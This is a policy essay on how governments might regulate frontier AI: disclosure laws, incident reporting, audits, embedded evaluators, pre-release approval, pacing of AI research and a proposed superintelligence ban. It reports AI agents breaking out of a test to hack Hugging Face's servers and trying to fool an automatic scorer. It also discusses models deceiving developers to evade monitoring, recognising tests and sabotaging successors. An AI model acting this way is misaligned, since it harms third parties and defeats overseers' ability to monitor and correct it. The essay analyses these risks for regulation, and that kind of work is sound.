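Winter and Bullock drew a different lesson than Amodei did from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Writing in April 2026, they observed that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal, and concluded that the law should protect employees who report dangers to the government. Amodei took the model as proof that disclosure was no longer enough. People who agree to wait for evidence can still disagree about whether they have it, unless they decide beforehand what would count.

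### Triggers, sunsets and reviews

Lawmakers can decide when to regulate by writing a trigger condition into the law, so that a rule takes effect only if a specified event occurs. If the event never occurs, the rule places no burden on companies. But it is hard to choose an event that will still indicate danger years later.

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, shows how quickly a trigger can become outdated. Its requirements would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but Winter and Bullock still think it made the bill's threshold more or less obsolete within months. They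 would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can. Elected politicians would then have less control over the definition, and small companies would have less assurance that it would never cover them. SB 1047's fixed threshold was probably meant to reassure those companies.

A trigger based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would track the danger more closely than one based on cost. But it would depend on tests that the model might recognize as tests, and someone independent of the developer would have to run them. Any trigger must come early enough for the regulator to respond. If a regulator needs a year to hire staff and write standards, a trigger that gives three months' warning is useless unless the regulator has prepared beforehand.

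A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The fees that drug companies pay for faster FDA reviews work this way. Congress authorized them for five years in 1992 and has renewed them every five years since. In the two-period example, a sunset makes it much more likely that an unnecessary restriction will end. But a useful rule will also end if Congress is deadlocked, which would be a serious mistake if the rule guards against permanent harm. A sunset therefore suits a heavy restriction based on weak evidence better than a reporting duty that costs little to meet. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would also expire unless renewed, but the Commerce Department could renew them without Congress.

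A ban on regulation can also have an expiry date. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the final version shortened this to five. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have blocked state rules before federal rules existed to replace them. Even five years is a long time for states to give up the option to regulate a field that changes this fast.

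A mandatory review keeps the rule in force but requires officials to reconsider it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Some of the act's basic definitions are harder to change. For instance, it regulates individual AI models rather than the companies that build them, and it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal duties.

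The European Commission's digital omnibus proposed changes to the AI Act before all of it had taken effect. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who generally favor revising rules, report that commentators saw American political pressure behind the proposal. Required reviews give both regulators and lobbyists a regular opportunity to seek changes. Lawmakers can limit lobbyists' influence by specifying in advance the evidence a review must consider, such as incident reports and test results, and by requiring officials to publish their reasons for any change.

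## Rules that buy information: disclosure, incident reports and audits

A government that wants more evidence before restricting AI can ask companies to describe what they are doing, require them to report what goes wrong, or have an outsider audit them. Officials can use the results to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. These measures don't stop a dangerous model, but they cost much less than delaying a release.

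### Voluntary commitments

The pledge that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

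- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it breaks into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, and the system could work well in a company whose board takes it seriously. But the reports go to the board, so the government may learn nothing from them. Each company also decides how much to spend. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that dropped one of the layers would risk only its reputation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pledge "morally binding", while Amodei,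 who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

A promise to publish something is the easiest kind of voluntary promise for outsiders to check. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger of losing control of AI. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that the company had not published them for its latest models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that breaking such a promise may be illegal in California.

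### Disclosure laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

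With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The state can therefore learn something about models the public never sees, like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

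The law holds developers to their own promises but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that promises little has few commitments to break. A developer can also weaken or drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a risk report on each model, while the public may see only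 summaries.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | The developer explains how it uses them | No required audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
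| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York entries come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), in which two law firms compare New York with Illinois.

These laws place a light burden on large developers. Even $20 million a year for compliance staff is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. An American fine of $1 million would be a twentieth of that compliance spending, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer to break the law. However, it could be fined for each violation, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity. The EU could fine a company of that size up to $1.5 billion.

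### What counts as an incident

Developers can describe their plans accurately and still be surprised by what their models do. The government can learn about those surprises through incident reports, but only if the law's definition of an incident includes them.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
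- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

Under this definition, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone got hurt. The same law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage.

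The attack on Hugging Face did not fit well either. The agents broke into another company's servers, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. They did try to fool the test's automatic scorer, so a lawyer might argue that the fourth category applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concluded that the law did not cover the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

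The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That category describes the July attack better. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack.

The definition of a reportable incident can also be too broad. If developers had to report every run in which an agent cheated, officials would get thousands of reports and struggle to find the serious ones. A better test might be whether a model left its test environment or entered a system without permission, even if it caused no harm. Developers can usually determine this soon after they notice an incident.

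Agreeing on which incidents must be reported can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. It warned that the term "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble in AI law.

Deadlines also depend on what the developer notices. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's security team received its first useful alert about the July attack on July 19, so if the law had covered the attack, a report would have been due by about August 3, more than three weeks after the agents took control of Hugging Face's servers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe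 that an incident occurred. Even with this shorter deadline, a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report than a careful one.

Aviation regulators encourage honest reporting by reducing the risk of punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty if the violation was accidental. California keeps AI incident reports out of public records, which should make developers more willing to file them, but the law doesn't similarly protect them from fines. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the reports with the companies' names removed.

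### Outside audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Starting in 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law and its own framework. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays, but it can't make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor can read unredacted documents and must describe any serious failure to comply. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. The state can demand access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact the state's copy too. An auditor might therefore find something important that neither the public nor the officials enforcing the law are entitled to read.

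The audit mainly tests whether a company did what it said it would. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily, much as Boeing's 737 MAX may have complied with the rules and still crashed. Audits are more useful when someone other than the developer has written the standard.

### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit also examines a company mostly after the fact, while embedded evaluators work there all year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as able to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly.

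Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models a company uses only internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it would benefit if they became more common, but the July attack supports its argument.

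Amodei has cited bank supervision as a precedent. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. They have a legal right to see the banks' records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Banks pay fees to fund much of this supervision, but they can't choose a different examiner if they dislike the findings. Access doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act effectively on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

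Anthropic's arrangement with METR provides some of the access but none of the legal power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks and holding about 15 interviews.

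In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, which that small team saw, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

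Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it redacted heavily. METR had negotiated permission to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. Otherwise, readers might have assumed they were seeing the full assessment.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the information was too sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Bank regulators, by contrast, can read their examiners' reports, which are also kept secret from the public.

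Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter post written before the assessment, that METR could not restrain Anthropic. The post pointed out that METR has few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that those ties did not keep it quiet. The stronger objection is that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

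Nobody has settled who should pay for outside evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, which protects METR's independence but limits how many people it can afford to send. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. That could pay for a much larger staff, but Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and choose the evaluators itself. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law.

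*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to require embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already accepted this burden. Such a law would impose it on Anthropic's rivals, but could also prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the evaluators' access later.

### Who is covered

The American state laws use two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Here is what three companies would owe if each had trained only one large model:

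| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Last year's revenue | $499 million | $501 million | $10 billion |
| Publish basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | No |
| Pay for a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes | No |
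| Risk a fine for breaking these rules | No | Yes | No |

Company A must report a critical incident, but neither California nor Illinois can fine it for failing to do so, because those penalties apply only to large developers. Company B has $2 million more in revenue. If its extra duties require ten people at $400,000 each and a $1 million audit, they cost $5 million a year, so Company A would be better off turning down an extra $2 million in sales. A fast-growing company is unlikely to do that. One whose revenue doubles every year would go from $499 million to $501 million in about two days.

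The bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would be in Company A's position, however capable its model was. Company C is exempt from the rules entirely because it used slightly less compute.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that laws should cover companies rather than models. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on how much computation went into training it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performs better when it has more computing power to think about a question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training compute to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations.

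Even measuring training compute is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to create artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, should the law also cover a smaller model that uses that design? States could answer these questions differently, and developers could choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

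Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. That would cover the laboratory without revenue and probably Company C. It would also let regulators look at dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. They still see a supporting role for rules about models.

A spending trigger also has gaps. A small team could cheaply modify a powerful open model, and companies could argue about which expenses count as AI research. The combination in the state laws is also hard to defend, because the main duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. Requiring either high spending or a large training run would leave fewer gaps but cover more companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt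 them.

### Requiring a person to review AI decisions

Some laws require oversight of individual decisions rather than of the developer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. Human oversight is one of the act's more expensive duties, but the government learns nothing from it unless reviewers report what they find.

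Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the computer, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, often following bad advice and overriding good advice. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty system by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

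Reviewers may also get worse at the job. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

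In a randomized experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to review an AI's work. The experiment was small and measured learning in a single session rather than decline over years. Shen and Tamkin ran it at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and had no commercial reason to want this result.

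A law can require tests of whether people reviewing AI decisions are paying attention. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and record whether the screener notices. A bank or public agency could slip known mistakes into the AI decisions its staff review. If the staff miss most of these mistakes, the organization could give them more time and training, or stop relying on human review for that task.

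## Rules that restrain: approval before release, limits on pace, and bans

A developer can file every report the law requires and still release a dangerous model. To prevent that, a government needs rules that block a model's release, slow work on the next one, or ban some kinds of AI. These rules put more of the burden on customers, who wait longer for better AI or never get it, so a legislator needs stronger reasons to adopt them.

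### Approval before release

Under pre-release approval, a developer may release a model only if it meets a safety standard, and may have to withdraw one that doesn't. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favoritism.

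The tests would show public authorities what each new model can do, and the power to block would let them keep a dangerous one from customers. But a rule about releases does not cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. In November Amodei called for extending the power to internal training and use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this but expects disputed judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

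Regulators who must approve models before release will sometimes clear dangerous ones and block safe ones. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are truly dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but also fail 10% of the safe ones. Regulators would then hold back one or two dangerous models and about ten safe ones. That may be justified if a dangerous release would do permanent harm, but not if the developer could fix the problem with an update. A second round of tests could clear many of the safe models but would add more delay.

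OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which came out eight days before Amodei's proposal, would also make testing mandatory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would make the decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

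This arrangement suits OpenAI, which would still make the final decisions about its own products. In one respect, though, the government would learn more than under Amodei's June proposal, because certified outside assessors would periodically examine the powerful models companies use internally and each company's progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and testing each model took a team 45 days, one team could test about eight of the twenty, and developers could release the other twelve untested. Three teams could test them all, so a modest budget increase would make a large difference. If the law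 instead made developers wait for the results however long testing took, the same shortage would create a growing queue of finished models, much as understaffing at the FDA once delayed drugs.

Khan's other main worry is that Congress would override state laws before their federal replacement could work. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress can do that in a sentence, but nobody has an agreed method of measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would need years to develop one. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this position on liability with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

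### Regulatory markets

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or licensed private bodies would run the tests. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the private version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators that can show convincingly how they would achieve that result, and every AI company has to hire one. Officials supervise the regulators and revoke the license of any that fails.

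Private regulators could pay AI experts far more than a public agency can. They would also have a reason to invent quicker and cheaper tests, since companies would prefer to hire a regulator that had them. But companies would also prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed.

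Regulatory markets would be difficult to try in frontier AI. A private regulator would have only about five large customers, so it might lose a fifth of its income if it offended one of them. The government would also struggle to tell a good regulator from a lucky one, because the disasters they are meant to prevent have never happened and there is no record to compare. Khan thinks that with so few developers, a government evaluator could be faster and more independent. They look more promising for ordinary AI products, which have many makers and enough accidents to measure.

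### Four ways to limit the pace

Unlike approval, which applies to a model that already exists, pacing affects how soon the next one arrives. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would involve. Leicht expects policymakers to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if better ones aren't ready.

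In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options, which the group worked out in about a week and calls tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models for internal use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

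Training could then resume if a company used at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In an example from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. The rule would cut that company's capability research by more than nine-tenths and more than triple the computing power available to customers. Customers would have plenty of today's AI, probably at lower prices, but would wait longer for better AI.

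Requiring publication makes the safety share easier to enforce. Inspectors would find it hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects involve some of both. A company that has to publish its code and results pays the full cost of a capability project but shares the benefit with its rivals, so it has little reason to disguise one as safety work. But researchers might avoid studying the company's best methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5%, allow some secrets, and raise the share once the rules seemed to work.

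Another option is to let a company use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when progress is fastest. If AI's usefulness to researchers doubled every three months, a nine-month-old model would be an eighth as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every three years, the old model would still be 84% as useful. People who doubt that AI research will speed up sharply therefore have little reason to object, since they would expect the lag to hardly matter. Customers would also get each model before the company's own researchers could fully use it, which would reduce the developer's head start over the public.

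The last option is a cap on assessed risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below a set level. The group gives 1% a month as an example and admits that this is enormously high. It is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, while the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total chance of takeover would be about 42%. The group would accept this much risk only because it estimates a 75% risk if development continues at full speed and thinks China could overtake a country that went much slower.

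| Option | What an inspector must observe | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to outside customers | Produce training data beforehand and use it when the pause ends |
| Minimum compute shares | The customers' work is genuine, and the company publishes its safety research | Have a friendly customer generate training data and send it back |
| Nine-month lag | Which models the company's researchers use, and for what | Describe capability research as testing or safety work |
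| Cap on assessed risk | The models, their security, and how the company would respond to a warning | Put pressure on the assessors, or persuade them with a weak argument |

The group suggests closing the loophole in the compute shares by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. A company could also do forbidden work on computers that the inspectors don't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could use this trick to get around nearly every limit on research, even a lag, which isn't defined in terms of computing power. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that outside auditors check the figures.

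In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run risk cap would be ideal, because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could withdraw that model and correct the cause without slowing everything else. By November the group's blog had published an argument against the idea, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. In it, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on loose judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work could then continue with official approval. Assessors might also favor some companies over others, or hold AI back for too long.

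Westover's objection also applies to pre-release approval, since an official who can block a model has to make the same kind of judgment. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which testers can measure fairly well, than for loss of control. Compute shares and lags avoid most of the problem because they apply whether or not anyone has proved danger, but this means they slow both safe and dangerous research.

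Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover and would use that time to arrange something more durable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such a cap as about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better. Ignoring politics, elifland and romeo would use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag matters more later.

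A year's delay is also a heavy burden if AI would have cured diseases in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down.

### Sixty days, or fourteen

In November, Amodei proposed a much shorter lag. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors, generation after generation, without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to developers using AI for routine research tasks, as they have for years.

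Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public that month.

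Forecasters have estimated how much time these waits would buy:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as Lifland did, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the postponed training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research continues.

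Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, six such waits add up to 84 days. That figure is generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, and the forecasters' estimates are less than half as long. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

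Häggström is clearly right about time. In September Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two, and Anthropic's wait would gain about a month. The experiment may still be useful as practice. If Anthropic can reliably keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days, a regulator has better reason to think that a 90-day rule would be enforceable. The regulator would still have to define "significantly greater" capabilities, because otherwise a developer could release a series of small upgrades and never have to wait. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement.

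### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban the development or deployment of artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before training, when there would be no model yet on which to run Amodei's June tests.

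The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The definition also covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves them.

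Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Casar says that companies in no other industry set rules according to their own tolerance for risk. A ban also doesn't depend on test results. If superintelligent AI could deceive its testers and nobody could switch it off, approval before release would come too late.

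*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both could lose work under a ban, which makes their support more credible, although their forecasts are as uncertain as anyone else's. A permanent ban rules out the extremely good outcome Cerón Uribe described along with the bad one.

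The bill's wording is its weakest point. Nobody can be sure a system is superintelligent before it exists, so the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but this objection is hard to dispute, since almost any chatbot can deceive someone. The word "matches" in the main definition might also cover systems the sponsors don't have in mind.

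Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and looks forward to medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors presumably intend a narrower reading. According to the summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, which suggests that a developer could sometimes fix a model instead of abandoning it. But a company at risk of dissolution would have to plan for the broad reading. Congress could reduce that burden by specifying the scores on particular tests that would trigger the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for limits on the technology, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

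### Preparing without slowing down

IFP offers an alternative for people who take automated AI research seriously but don't want to slow it yet. Its recommendations are meant to be ones a government wouldn't regret following, whether or not the danger proved real. IFP wants the United States to use its existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on such guidelines and on verification technology. These measures would impose little burden and make a later agreement easier to reach, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous system.

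Another item on the list is harder to call low-regret. IFP wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in America, but if rapid AI research is dangerous, more computing power could bring the danger closer. IFP argues that a larger American lead would make it possible to slow down later. That helps only if the government uses the lead to slow down, and the law on data centers would not require it to.

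### Ranking the instruments

The ranks below are judgments, and adjacent ranks often differ only slightly. Oversight includes both what public authorities can see and what people can get corrected or stopped.

| Instrument | Burden (1 = lightest) | Oversight gained (1 = most) | Reversal (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret preparation | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Mandatory tests without power to block | 2 | 7 | 2 |
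| Approval before release and internal use | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Cap on assessed risk | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Minimum compute shares (70% and 25%) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Pause | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | 8 | 1 | 8 |

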